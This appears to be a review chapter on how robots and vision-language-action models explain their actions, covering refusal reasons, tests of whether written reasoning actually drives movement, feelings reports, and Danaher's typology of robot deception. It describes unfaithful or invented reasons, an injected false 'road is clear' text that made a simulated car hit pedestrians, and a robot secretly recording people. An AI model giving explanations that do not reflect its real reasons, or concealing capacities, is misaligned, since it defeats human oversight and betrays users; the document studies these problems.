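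| The key circumstances and a redundant action | "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going to open it first. Then I'll go to the table." | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's beliefs | "The dishwasher is closed, the cups are on the table, and I can't open the door with my hands full." | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's intentions | "I'm going to open the dishwasher, go to the table, pick up the cups and load them." | 3.34 |

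The overall goal probably scored so low because the user had set it and already knew it. SHRDLU's "because you asked me to" would have the same problem if it were the first answer given. The link with surprise may also help explain the low rating for why-questions in Wachowiak and colleagues' survey, which mostly showed robots doing routine work.

People saw all six explanations of each action together, which may have made the differences more obvious than they would be in a kitchen. The ratings also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, so they show which explanations sounded useful but not whether anyone would have noticed a false one.

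Wang and colleagues used these results to design two procedures, one of which determines when the robot explains an action. The robot keeps a list of the actions a user would expect after each action, and explains any action that isn't on the list. It then adds that action, so it doesn't explain the same sequence twice. But the list doesn't take circumstances into account, so going to the cupboard after picking up a mug would count as expected even if the user had just said the cupboard was full.

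The other procedure decides what to say. It collects the conditions behind the current plan and any larger plans it belongs to, then goes through the upcoming steps until it finds one that changes one of those conditions. In the example, the condition is that the dishwasher is closed and the step is opening it, so the robot mentions both. The researchers built a simulated household robot that works this way, but they didn't test its explanations on users.

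### Refusing a command and saying why

A refusal needs a reason that helps the person decide what to do next, such as asking someone for permission or giving a different command. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, describe robots that run four checks before obeying. Their software, DIARC, checks whether:

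1. the speaker has the authority to give the command
2. the robot is able to carry it out
3. the robot has an obligation or permission to do so
4. the action would comply with the robot's norms, such as safety rules

The researchers demonstrated one refusal for each check, using real robots.

| Command | What stopped the robot | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a mug | The mug's owner hadn't given permission | The mug belongs to Ravenna, and the robot needs her permission |
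| Do a squat | It had no procedure for crouching | It doesn't know how to crouch down |
| Walk backwards | It couldn't confirm that the area behind it was safe | It has no rear sensors |
| Release a knife while its arms are raised | The knife could harm the person in front of it | Releasing the knife is unsafe |

The mug example shows how DIARC finds its reason. The robot has a rule that using an object isn't proper if it belongs to someone who hasn't given permission. It also has a stored fact that the mug belongs to Ravenna, and no record of her permission. It concludes that using the mug isn't proper, and since it may hand over only things that are proper to use, it refuses. It then states the rule's two conditions after "because", so the reasons it gives are the facts that caused the refusal.

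The robot doesn't always give the whole reason. It could also have walked backwards if someone it trusted had confirmed that the area was safe, but to keep its answer short, it mentioned only the missing sensors. When the person then said that the area was safe, the robot replied that it couldn't know this because it didn't trust them. Scheutz and colleagues note that telling people they aren't trusted can offend them, and that a stranger who learns whom the robot trusts could more easily impersonate that person.

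A reason can also be faithful but misleading. The robot that refused to squat couldn't crouch because it had wheels instead of legs. Its database didn't contain that fact, so it said it didn't know how. The person in the demonstration had just taught it the steps of a squat, and someone in that position might reasonably try to teach it to crouch as well.

These four conversations show that the mechanism works, but not how often it would give the right reason in daily use. The researchers call their methods very limited, because a robot would also have to foresee an action's consequences beyond the immediate situation.

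### When a language model writes the explanation

SHRDLU, WHY and DIARC use fixed rules and phrases to put stored reasons into words. Many newer robots instead use a language model to write explanations from the execution log. LeMasurier and colleagues compared the two approaches using a behaviour tree, which suits such a test because researchers can trace which check led to an action and mark an explanation as wrong even if it reads well.

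A program that uses templates looks up the reason and puts it into words. A language model often has to work out the reason first, because many logs list only what happened and when. For the overlooked white mug, the log might list only that the robot detected the blue mug, opened the cupboard and put the mug inside. If the owner asks why the robot left the white one, a program like SHRDLU would find no matching record and say so. A language model that also receives a photo of the sink might notice the coffee in the white mug and answer, "I left it because it wasn't empty."

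Scheutz and colleagues argue that reasons constructed afterwards for a neural network's behaviour can be outright deceptive, because nothing guarantees that they describe what drove the decision.

Builders can reduce the risk by having the planner store a reason with each choice, as SHRDLU did, and limiting the language model to rewording it. Another program can then compare the reason in the answer with the stored one. If there is no stored reason, the robot can say that it doesn't know. This doesn't work for choices made inside a VLA, because a VLA doesn't produce a separate record of its reasons.

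A listener usually can't tell an invented reason from a real one, because both can fit the action and sound sensible. Language models learn from text in which people explain their actions, so they are good at producing convincing reasons. People also invent reasons for their own behaviour without noticing, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. Checking the facts may not expose an invented reason. An owner who doubts the robot can look in the white mug and find the coffee, which makes the wrong explanation more convincing.

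## Whether the stated reasoning produces the movement

Many robots write out their reasoning before they move, so researchers can test whether the reasoning affects the movement, which an owner can't do. Suppose a robot writes "The white mug has coffee in it, so I'll take the blue one" and takes the blue mug. Researchers could change the text so that the coffee is in the blue mug. If the arm then goes to the white mug, the written reasoning was helping to determine its movement. If the arm takes the blue mug no matter how the text is changed, the choice came from something other than the written reasoning.

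### Faithful, useful and convincing

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose its action, from functional reasoning, which improves its performance. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, since learning to write it may help even a robot like ZR-0, whose movements never depend on the text. It can also be faithful but harmful, as when a robot writes that a full mug is empty and therefore tips it upside down. Plausibility is separate from both because it depends on the listener.

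Researchers can test whether the stated reasoning is useful by leaving it out. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of several driving models, each with different information missing. Leaving out the reasoning made little difference to the planned paths, while leaving out the car's own motion and its route made them much worse. One version received no images and produced no reasoning, yet it planned as well as or better than the full version.

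These results show that the reasoning wasn't very useful, but the full version may still have followed it. A car could plan equally well with and without reasoning, and still follow the reasoning when it has some. Song and colleagues also measured which parts of the text the network attended to while planning, and found that it attended mostly to the motion and route data. This suggests that the reasoning had little influence, but changing the reasoning would be a more direct test.

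### A chain from observation to action

Foutter and colleagues formally define faithfulness for driving models. They treat the reasoning as a chain, illustrated here with a tree fallen across the road.

| Step | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | o | Camera images of the tree |
| Description | z₁ | "A tree blocks my lane. The lane to the left is clear." |
| Justification | z₂ | "I need to go around the tree." |
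| Manoeuvre | z₃ | "Change to the left lane." |
| Action | a | The path the car plans to follow |

In a faithful model, each step depends only on the one before it:

p(a, z₁, z₂, z₃ | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

Foutter and colleagues call a model's reasoning mechanistically faithful if the images affect the path only through the text. Testing this requires an intervention, in which researchers overwrite one reasoning step, let the model continue from there, and look at the path. If they change "keep to the lane" to "turn right", the car should turn right, even though the images still support staying in the lane.

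No useful driver could meet this standard if it were taken literally. "Turn right" doesn't specify where the kerb is, so the car still needs its cameras to get around the corner. It is more realistic to require that the text determine the manoeuvre and the cameras supply the details.

Interventions are also impractical to run throughout training. Foutter and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, behavioural faithfulness, which looks for contradictions in what the model has already produced. It consists of five questions:

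1. Does the description match the images?
2. Does the justification follow from the description?
3. Does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
4. Does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the path fit the justification?

The reasoning is consistent only if every answer is yes. If the text affects the movement through its meaning, a mechanistically faithful model would always pass this check, so consistency is necessary for faithfulness. Without that assumption, a faithful model could fail. For example, if a car turned left whenever its text read "right", the text would control the car completely and still fail the check.

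Consistency between a model's text and its movement doesn't show that the text produces the movement. One part of the network could plan a path around the tree directly from the images, while another part uses the same images to write about going around it. The answers to all five questions would be yes, but deleting the text wouldn't change the movement. Wu and colleagues' SEAL avoids this problem by using the written plan to select the movement.

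### Rewarding consistent reasoning

Foutter and colleagues first examined whether a model that learns to drive better also learns to reason better. They compared NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. For each of 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each text matched the scene.

Reinforcement learning improved the path's sideways accuracy most reliably when it also improved the stated reasoning. But accuracy also improved when neither version's reasoning matched the scene, and when the earlier version's reasoning was better. The study had 200 samples spread over several categories, so it can't establish how closely accuracy and reasoning are linked.

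The researchers then built a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model that answers the five questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled Pinocchio's training examples, some of which contained deliberate contradictions. On 100 examples that four people also labelled, Gemini's labels matched the majority's 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the question. Pinocchio reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on new examples.

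Next, they trained a driving model on about 100,000 scenes, rewarding it for an accurate path and for a good score from Pinocchio. The table compares it with other versions on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, which wasn't in the training data.

| Training | Passed all five checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
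| Reward for reasoning that agrees with reference texts | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Reward for an accurate path and Pinocchio's score | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio raised consistency by 4 percentage points over the best alternative and by 18 points over training for accuracy alone, but its paths were slightly less accurate. Most of its advantage over the best alternative came from paths that fitted the text better, although the alternative described the scene better.

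Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training examples and graded these results, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. The training also rewarded agreement between text and path without checking which one produced the other.

In a further test, Gemini was used to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. Pinocchio's model responded to the hazard consistently in both its text and its path in 7.6% of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. When a cyclist appeared, Alpamayo generated text saying it would yield, but its planned path steered without slowing down.

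Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't prove that the stated reasoning produces the movement, because editing a fire into the images could change the text and the path separately.

### A robot that says left and reaches right

Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026), in *Says Left, Reaches Right*, intervened inside a model instead. They studied Galaxea G0.5, a VLA for two-armed robots that seems well suited to faithful reasoning because a single network produces its words and movements in one stream. It first writes a plan, such as reaching for a door handle with the right gripper, then outputs an arm token that selects an arm and action tokens that encode the movement.

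G0.5 has two kinds of memory. Six of its 24 layers use attention, which keeps an entry for every earlier token and looks up the relevant ones. The other 18 are recurrent and keep a fixed-size summary that they update with each new token.

The researchers used the Jacobian lens to change what the model was about to say. This method translates a network's internal activity into the words it is about to produce. They swapped the activity for "left" with the activity for "right" in 13 layers while the model read its instruction and wrote its plan.

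The researchers had 75 suitable samples, each with an instruction that named one hand. The plan named a side in 51 of them. One arm clearly reached in 35, and it was always the arm named in the instruction. The table shows what happened after each change. "Forced" means the researchers inserted the tokens for the other side themselves.

| What the researchers changed | Plans that switched sides | Reaches that switched arms |
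|---|---|---|
| The hand named in the instruction | 30 of 51 | 10 of 35 |
| "Left" and "right" in the internal activity | 45 of 51 | 0 of 35 |
| Plan words | Forced | 2 of 35 |
| Plan words and arm tokens | Forced | 3 of 35 |
| The same, plus attention memory from an instruction naming the other hand | Forced | 6 of 35 |
| The same, but with recurrent memory instead | Forced | 21 of 35 |

The internal edit changed the side in 88% of the plans that named one, but it didn't redirect any reaches. In eight cases, the plan named one side but the robot reached with the other arm, the one in the original instruction. The edit did stop 11 of the 35 reaches, while random edits of the same size typically stopped four.

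Changing the instruction itself redirected only ten reaches, so zero out of 35 is less extreme than it looks, though the difference is still statistically significant.

Recurrent memory had by far the largest effect on the arm, redirecting 60% of reaches once the researchers forced the plan and arm tokens. Part of this effect came from removing the memory of the original hand. When they used recurrent memory from an instruction that mentioned a "free" or "bare" hand without naming a side, 10 and 12 reaches switched.

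The researchers also copied the output of individual layers from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. A single attention layer accounted for 44% of the change in the plan's wording and none of the change in the action tokens. The recurrent layers together accounted for all of the change in the action tokens. G0.5 therefore seems to produce its words and its movements through partly separate routes within one network.

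A recurrent memory doesn't always cause this split. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk tested Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a language model with the same architecture as G0.5 but no robot training, on a text task. The model had to write a plan for moving a marker left or right, then output the marker's positions as digits. When they forced the plan to name the wrong side, the digits followed the plan in 192 of 200 cases. G0.5 can't do this text task, so the comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from robot training or from the task.

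The study covers one model, and its main result comes from 35 reaches. The researchers converted the action tokens into joint positions but never ran them on a robot. They also chose their statistical tests after exploring the same samples.

Experiments with real robots support the broader point that a network can contain information without acting on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) told robots to pick up a different object from the one they had learned to pick up in that scene. They tested two VLAs that were not writing out their reasoning. One went for the familiar object in 81% of real-world trials and the requested object in 11%, and the other did so in 94% and 4%. Yet a simple classifier could accurately identify the requested object from the networks' internal activity.

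### Cutting the reasoning short

Other experiments suggest that written reasoning can affect movement. One approach is to interrupt it. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, let a robot model write only the first i steps of its embodied chain of thought, then made it output a movement straight away. Their measure, action faithfulness, is the distance between that movement, Aᵢ, and the movement after the full text, A:

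AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The score is the sum of the differences in each component of the movement. If the full text leads to (3, 0, 1) and the shortened text to (1, 0, 1), the score is 2. A high score means that the missing steps would have changed the movement.

The score was notably low when the model wrote no reasoning at all, meaning its movement was then fairly close to its movement with the full text. Duan and colleagues attribute this to having built the model on OpenVLA, which moves without writing anything. But if removing all of the text changes the movement less than removing some of it, part of the effect of partial removal may arise because a half-finished text disrupts the model. The measure also doesn't show whether the movement changed in the way the missing text described.

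Duan and colleagues developed a faster way to produce the reasoning and used the measure to check whether the added speed reduced faithfulness. Their fastest version updates the text in the background while the robot moves, which cut the time per step in simulation from 5.0 seconds to 0.7. It generally scored lower on action faithfulness, probably because the text lagged behind the movement.

### Rewriting a car's reasoning

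Replacing the text with different text is more informative because researchers can compare the movement with the new text. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with several driving models in a simulator. As a control, they put each model's own text back in by the same method, which changed nothing.

The replacements reversed the initial impression that the driving model ORION was the most faithful. Before them, ORION's text agreed with its speed at least 74% of the time in every situation tested, while agreement for Alpamayo 1.5 fell as low as 13%.

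The researchers took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of another drive. The inserted text shortened the distance the car planned to cover in the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 metres. The text therefore affected the car, but not through its meaning. ORION's words and movements probably agreed because both responded to the same images.

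The content of the text affected how Alpamayo 1.5 planned to move. On an empty road, texts about a pedestrian or a car ahead made it plan to cover 0.35 to 0.39 metres less in the next two seconds, and a text telling it to accelerate made it plan to cover 0.08 metres more. The effect built up as it drove, and after 5.9 seconds with text about a car that wasn't there, it had travelled 20 metres less than normal. These effects may be larger than on real roads, because the simulator's images differ from those Alpamayo was trained on.

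Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested whether correcting Alpamayo's reasoning would make it drive better. They distinguish correctability (whether a system can detect and fix bad reasoning) from actionability (whether the fix changes the movement as intended). In one scene, Alpamayo detected a green light for traffic going straight and generated reasoning in favour of accelerating, although it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers replaced this reasoning with text about the yellow arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop.

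A second model, TRUST, was trained to make such corrections automatically. It reads the text as Alpamayo writes it and predicts whether the finished text will be correct. If an error seems likely, TRUST favours words more likely to lead to a correct text. This raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model.

With TRUST, the collision rate on 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 drives, it fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant. Since TRUST changed only the text, the improvement on difficult drives must have come through the reasoning.

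### Rewriting a robot arm's reasoning

Karnik and colleagues got a very different result with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. TRUST raised the share of correct statements about what the gripper was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate over 1,509 simulated tasks barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%. The new texts turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

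The researchers also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the original texts. After a statement that the robot would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, did the opposite in 14.9%, and stayed almost still in the rest. The cases with little movement are hard to interpret, because a robot may write that it is going to grasp a pot well before reaching it. The opposite movements are more troubling. After statements about releasing an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

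In a smaller test of 100 tasks, the robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with a correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. It also succeeded 91% of the time when the researchers reversed its stated actions, for example by changing "grasp" to "release". None of these differences was statistically significant. Changing the text altered some of the gripper's commands, but gibberish altered about as many as a meaningful edit did.

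In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that text could redirect the same model. In ten tasks from LIBERO-Goal, part of the LIBERO benchmark, they renamed objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
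| Correct | The model's own, with objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | What the model writes when given the correct instruction | 59.3% |

With the wrong instruction, supplying the right reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points, and all ten tasks improved. Only the reasoning named the right object, so the arm must have been using it. The researchers didn't test the wrong instruction without any reasoning, so some of the gain may have come from removing the wrong reasoning. They had predicted that success would end up 5 to 15 points below normal, but it was 38 points below.

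### Why the same model gives different results

The choice of tasks explains much of the difference between the two studies. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so the robot can't tell from the images whether its task is to turn on the stove or do something else. In other parts of LIBERO, the robot can largely infer the task from the scene. When Trinh and colleagues renamed objects in the robot's reasoning, success fell by only 3 to 6 points in those parts, compared with about 20 on LIBERO-Goal.

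Jiang and colleagues' results for four other robot models fit this explanation. When they replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, the models' success rate on LIBERO-Goal fell to between 4% and 12%. On a part of LIBERO where each scene has its own target object, the models still succeeded 49% to 87% of the time.

The kind of statement also matters. Trinh and colleagues changed which object the text named, while most of Karnik and colleagues' corrections concerned what the gripper was holding or should do next. The robot can see that, so it needs the text less. Karnik and colleagues did rename objects in their 100-task test and found no loss, but a test that small could have missed a drop of up to 5 points.

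DeepThinkVLA's training helps explain why its text has any influence. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) first taught the model to imitate example texts, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. To test whether reasoning helped the model adapt, they changed how the robot's actions played out in the simulator.

| Model | Drop in success after the change |
|---|---|
| Similar model without reasoning | 31.6 points |
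| After imitating example texts | 32.0 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.4 points |
| After reinforcement learning, with its reasoning hidden | 27.7 points |

Imitation alone produced reasoning that didn't help the robot adapt. After reinforcement learning, the reasoning text accounted for 3.3 points of the 7.6-point improvement, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the robot reading its own reasoning.

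### How the designs compare

SHRDLU's stated reasons matched its goals by design, so there was no need to test whether they produced its movements. Neural models differ in how their text can affect the robot's movement, and these differences don't reliably predict how much the text matters.

| Model | Route from text to movement | Effect of changing the text |
|---|---|---|
| ZR-0 | None, because a mask blocks it | None possible |
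| ORION | The model compresses its text into a single planning token | Changes the path, but not according to its meaning |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | A separate path generator reads the text and the images | Changes speed as the text describes |
| DeepThinkVLA | The model reads the text and the instruction together before it moves | Object names can redirect the arm, but statements about grasping have no consistent effect |
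| G0.5 | Words and movements come from one stream | Changing the plan's words rarely redirects the arm |

G0.5 has the most unified design, but its written plan has little effect on its movement, while Alpamayo 1.5 has a separate path generator that follows the text. Training may matter more than a unified design. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to strengthen the link between text and action in Alpamayo 1.5, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the text had effects three to five times weaker in the older Alpamayo R1. Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data, which may explain part of the difference.

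When a robot's stated reasoning controls its actions, people can also correct the robot by changing the text. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which rewriting a robot's reasoning according to human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. But such a robot will also act on false reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 in the simulator and inserted text saying that the road was clear. Without the false text, the car stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four, though it always stopped for another car that filled the lane.

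How much a robot's stated reasoning controls its movement can therefore vary between situations, even within a single model. A kitchen robot's reasoning might determine which mug it picks up but have no reliable effect on when it lets go, so researchers would need to test each kind of statement separately.

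## Reports of feelings and self-awareness

Wachowiak and colleagues collected questions for household robots, including "Did you enjoy the task?" A robot that has just loaded the dishwasher could answer this in at least four ways.

| Answer | What the robot claims | What evidence could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | It has feelings, and the task gave it a pleasant one | Whether it chooses the task again, and whether it has an internal state that works like enjoyment |
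| "No." | It didn't enjoy the task | The same evidence, but the answer is also true if the robot feels nothing |
| "I have no feelings." | It never feels anything | How the robot works, together with a theory of which systems can feel |
| "I don't know whether I have any." | It can't settle the question | Whether the robot has information that would settle it |

When a robot is asked whether it enjoyed a task, answering "no" can be true but misleading. "No" would also be true of a dishwasher, which can't enjoy anything, but the answer implies that the robot could have enjoyed the task, and its owner may conclude that it was bored.

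A robot that says "I have no feelings" takes a side on a disputed question, just as it would by saying that it has feelings, even if the denial sounds modest. If engineers trained the robot to deny having feelings, it would do so whether or not the denial was true.

The fourth answer is the easiest to defend, because it can be true whether or not the robot has feelings. People who are sure that machines can't feel would still reject its implication that the question is open. The robot could add something its owner can check, such as "but I finished in ten minutes and didn't break anything."

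### Why feelings are harder to check

Engineers can test a robot's report of a belief by comparing it with the robot's records, and its report of an intention by changing the plan and checking whether the arm follows. Suppose a robot says it enjoyed the dishwasher job. Its log shows a high score for how well the job went, and it picks that job whenever it has a choice. This evidence supports "I gave the task a high score" and "I'd choose it again". Whether it also supports "I enjoyed it" depends on whether such a state amounts to enjoyment, which engineers can't determine from the log.

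Chella, Pipitone and colleagues (2020), in *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech*, distinguish two kinds of awareness. Awareness as self-monitoring means directing attention to oneself, including one's thoughts and body. Awareness as experience means perceiving things "from within", as sensations or images. Self-monitoring can leave traces that engineers can compare with a robot's report, but there is no agreed way to detect experience in a machine.

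The robot's words are weak evidence too, because a language model can produce a convincing "yes" without any state that resembles enjoyment.

### The silenced robots

Self-monitoring is easier to test. The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a test in 2005, and Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues carried it out with robots in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (2015). Floridi's puzzle has five pills, of which three are harmless placebos and two are "dumbing" pills that leave whoever takes them unable to speak. Three robots take one pill each, and a tester asks which kind they received.

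The researchers used three Naos, a small humanoid model, and tapped sensors on their heads in place of giving them pills. They had muted two of the robots without telling any of them which. The test then went as follows:

1. The tester asked, "Which pill did you receive?"
2. Each robot tried to prove that it hadn't received a dumbing pill, and failed for lack of evidence.
3. Each robot tried to say "I don't know", but the two muted ones made no sound.
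4. The third robot heard itself speak, added this fact to its knowledge and tried the proof again.
5. It announced, "Sorry, I know now!" and explained that it had proved it hadn't received a dumbing pill.

The proof has three premises and a conclusion:

- A robot that takes a dumbing pill can't speak afterwards.
- I took either a dumbing pill or a placebo.
- I have spoken since taking it.
- Therefore, I took a placebo.

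The word "I" is essential. A robot that knew only that the Nao on the left had spoken couldn't conclude anything about its own pill unless it also knew that it was the Nao on the left. The researchers' logic therefore has a special symbol for statements that a robot makes about itself as itself.

Although the robot apologised, its first answer was correct. It didn't know which pill it had taken, and saying so gave it the evidence it needed. A muted robot couldn't work out its own pill in the same way. The first premise is that dumbing pills cause silence, not that only dumbing pills do, so silence alone doesn't prove that the robot took one.

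### What passing the test shows

The robot detected an effect of its own action, recorded that it had performed the action, and used that record to answer a question about itself. The researchers could check the answer because they knew which robots they had muted.

However, they also supplied the premises and chose a rule of inference that made this proof easier. In an earlier version with a simulated robot, they gave the program the statement that it had said "I don't know", rather than having it hear the words, and then asked the question again.

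The test with real robots also doesn't show that the Nao could recognise its own voice. Since the other two robots were silent, it would have passed even if it had assumed that every "I don't know" came from itself. Playing the same words through another robot's speaker would be a harder test. An engineer could write a much simpler program that answers "placebo" whenever its microphone picks up sound after it tries to speak. That program would give the right answer here but couldn't give the proof that Floridi's test requires.

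Bringsjord and colleagues had previously programmed a simulated robot called Cogito to pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child notices a mark on its own body by looking in a mirror. Here, too, they had written the key step in advance, as a rule that any agent that makes the same movements as Cogito, at the same time and on two occasions, is Cogito's reflection. When Cogito saw a red splotch on the reflection's head, it concluded that it had one too and wiped its forehead.

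Bringsjord doesn't believe that any of these robots is self-conscious. He thinks that true self-consciousness requires experience and that no machine can have it, though he notes that some of his co-authors may disagree. He presents the work as engineering robots to pass well-defined tests. The result doesn't support the view that machines could have experiences, because a robot doesn't need to feel anything to complete the proof.

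### Robots that think aloud

The third Nao learned something by hearing itself speak. Chella and colleagues propose giving robots inner speech so that they do this regularly. People use inner speech when they silently talk themselves through a problem, and psychologists have linked it to planning, remembering goals and self-awareness.

The proposed robot has components that classify shapes, recognise speech and produce speech. It also has a short-term memory and long-term memories for facts and procedures. It runs in a cycle that links action, perception and memory, and one of its actions is talking to itself. A kitchen robot like this might say to itself, "The cupboard is shut. My gripper is full, so I'll put the mug down first."

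The robot can speak these words aloud, so that people nearby can follow what it is doing and judge how much to trust it. Chella and colleagues also expect inner speech to increase trust by making the robot seem more human. These effects could conflict, because people who trust a robot more for sounding human may trust it even when its reasoning is poor. An experiment would therefore need to measure both whether people who overhear the robot trust it more and whether they get better at predicting its mistakes.

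A robot's audible inner speech needs the same checks as its other stated reasoning. Listeners may be less suspicious of words they overhear than of a direct answer, even though the robot's builders meant people to hear those words.

Chella and colleagues also recommend that a robot stop ruminating as soon as it starts, because repetitive and anxious attention to one's own faults is associated with depression in people. A robot that ruminated might keep thinking about a broken plate instead of sweeping it up.

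### Three kinds of robot deception

A robot that says it enjoyed a task but has no feelings may be deceiving its owner. In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher Danaher counts a robot's signal as deceptive if it violates the expectations people normally have of such a signal and serves an ulterior purpose, whether the robot's or someone else's. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal misrepresents.

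| Danaher's term | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External state deception | Misrepresents the outside world | A medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment |
| Superficial state deception | Signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks | A robot says it enjoyed a task but feels nothing |
| Hidden state deception | Conceals a capacity or inner state that it has | A robot looks away while a hidden camera keeps recording |

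Danaher thinks the ordinary rules about lying cover the first kind. He argues that the second usually isn't deception, based on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. People can't observe each other's feelings, so a woman who wonders whether her partner loves her has to judge by how he behaves. Danaher argues the same standard should apply to robots. If a robot consistently behaves as if it has a feeling, people are justified in treating the feeling as genuine, and the lack of a biological brain isn't enough to overrule that evidence.

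Danaher treats behaviour as evidence of feelings, but he doesn't hold that feelings are nothing more than behaviour. He also accepts that a single signal can mislead. For example, eyes painted on a robot don't show that it can see. A better test is whether it can describe what people are wearing or follow them with its gaze. By this standard, "Yes, I enjoyed it" is weak evidence from a robot that shows no other sign of liking or disliking anything.

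He considers hiding a capacity the worst of the three because it can be betrayal. He borrows from the philosopher Avishai Margalit a distinction between thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship, which involve loyalty and a shared history. A robot that makes coffee in a café has only a thin relation with its customers. A companion robot that has laughed with its owner and helped them for years could have a thick one, and it would then break a duty of loyalty if it secretly recorded its owner for a company.

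Danaher points out that this argument depends on his previous one. He argues that if every friendship with a robot is fake, it is hard to explain what the robot has betrayed. But people feel betrayed by con artists who only pretended to be their friends, so betrayal may not require a real friendship.

### Replies to Danaher

Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, objects that the second and third kinds of deception are hard to separate. A robot that fakes empathy also conceals that it has none, and one that fakes pain conceals that it can't be hurt. He considers both kinds deception and thinks either can be a betrayal. A robot that had feelings but said "I have no feelings" would also fit both kinds, because its false statement would hide an inner state.

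Sætra also warns about what he calls partial deception, in which people know that a robot is a machine but can't help reacting to it as if it were alive. He argues that repeated deception by robots could eventually make people trust each other less. This is a prediction, and he calls for research on how large the effect would be.

Another objection, from Musiał's *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* (2023), is that Danaher's approach makes it impossible to tell whether a robot is faking an inner state in a particular case. Danaher can reply that inconsistent behaviour would expose a fake, but this wouldn't expose a robot that faked the feeling consistently.

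Smids (2020) argues in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* that the strongest version of ethical behaviourism depends on finding the best explanation of a robot's behaviour, which requires looking at more than the behaviour itself. This seems right for robots that use language models. A robot could say that it enjoyed a task because it did, or because it was trained on human text, and choosing between these explanations requires knowing how the robot works.

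Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception can occur without an intention to deceive. They focus on the person who ends up with a false belief, and consider the deception wrong if it harms individuals or society. If an owner stops seeing friends because a robot says it gets lonely, on their view this could be wrongful deception even if nobody at the manufacturer meant to mislead.

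### What people think of the three kinds

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) describes an online experiment based on Danaher's distinction. Each of 498 participants read one of three stories and rated the robot's behaviour.

| What the robot did | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Lied to an elderly woman about her dead husband | 22.7 | 62.4 |
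| Expressed pain while helping a colleague move a heavy object | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| Secretly recorded people while working as a housekeeper in a rented home | −74.6 | 78.3 |

Participants agreed with Danaher that hiding a capacity is the worst of the three cases. But they rated the expression of pain about as deceptive as the lie, although he thinks such signals usually aren't deceptive. They were also no more likely to be unsure about the expression of pain than about the other two cases, so whether it is deceptive may divide philosophers more than it divides the public.

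The reasons participants gave help explain their ratings. Many justified the lie as a way to spare the woman distress. The most common defence of the robot that expressed pain was that it wanted to bond with its colleagues. In the recording story, 111 of the 161 participants said the owner or manager of the home was also being deceptive.

However, each kind of deception had only one story. People would probably have approved much less of a lie told to sell medical treatment than of one told to comfort a widow, so the ratings can't show how people judge each kind in general.

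### What listeners expect

Surveys also suggest that people object to machines expressing feelings, though less so when the phrase is a common courtesy. The AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?* reports a March 2024 survey of UK adults, with 1,498 people in the final analysis. When asked whether it was acceptable for a chatbot to express joy or loneliness, 61% were opposed and 19% were in favour. But 52% were comfortable with a chatbot saying it was "happy to help", and 26% objected.

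The survey was about text chatbots, and people may react differently to a robot with a face and a voice. Many respondents were also undecided, and "neither agree nor disagree / don't know" was the most common response to three of the four questions about mental states.

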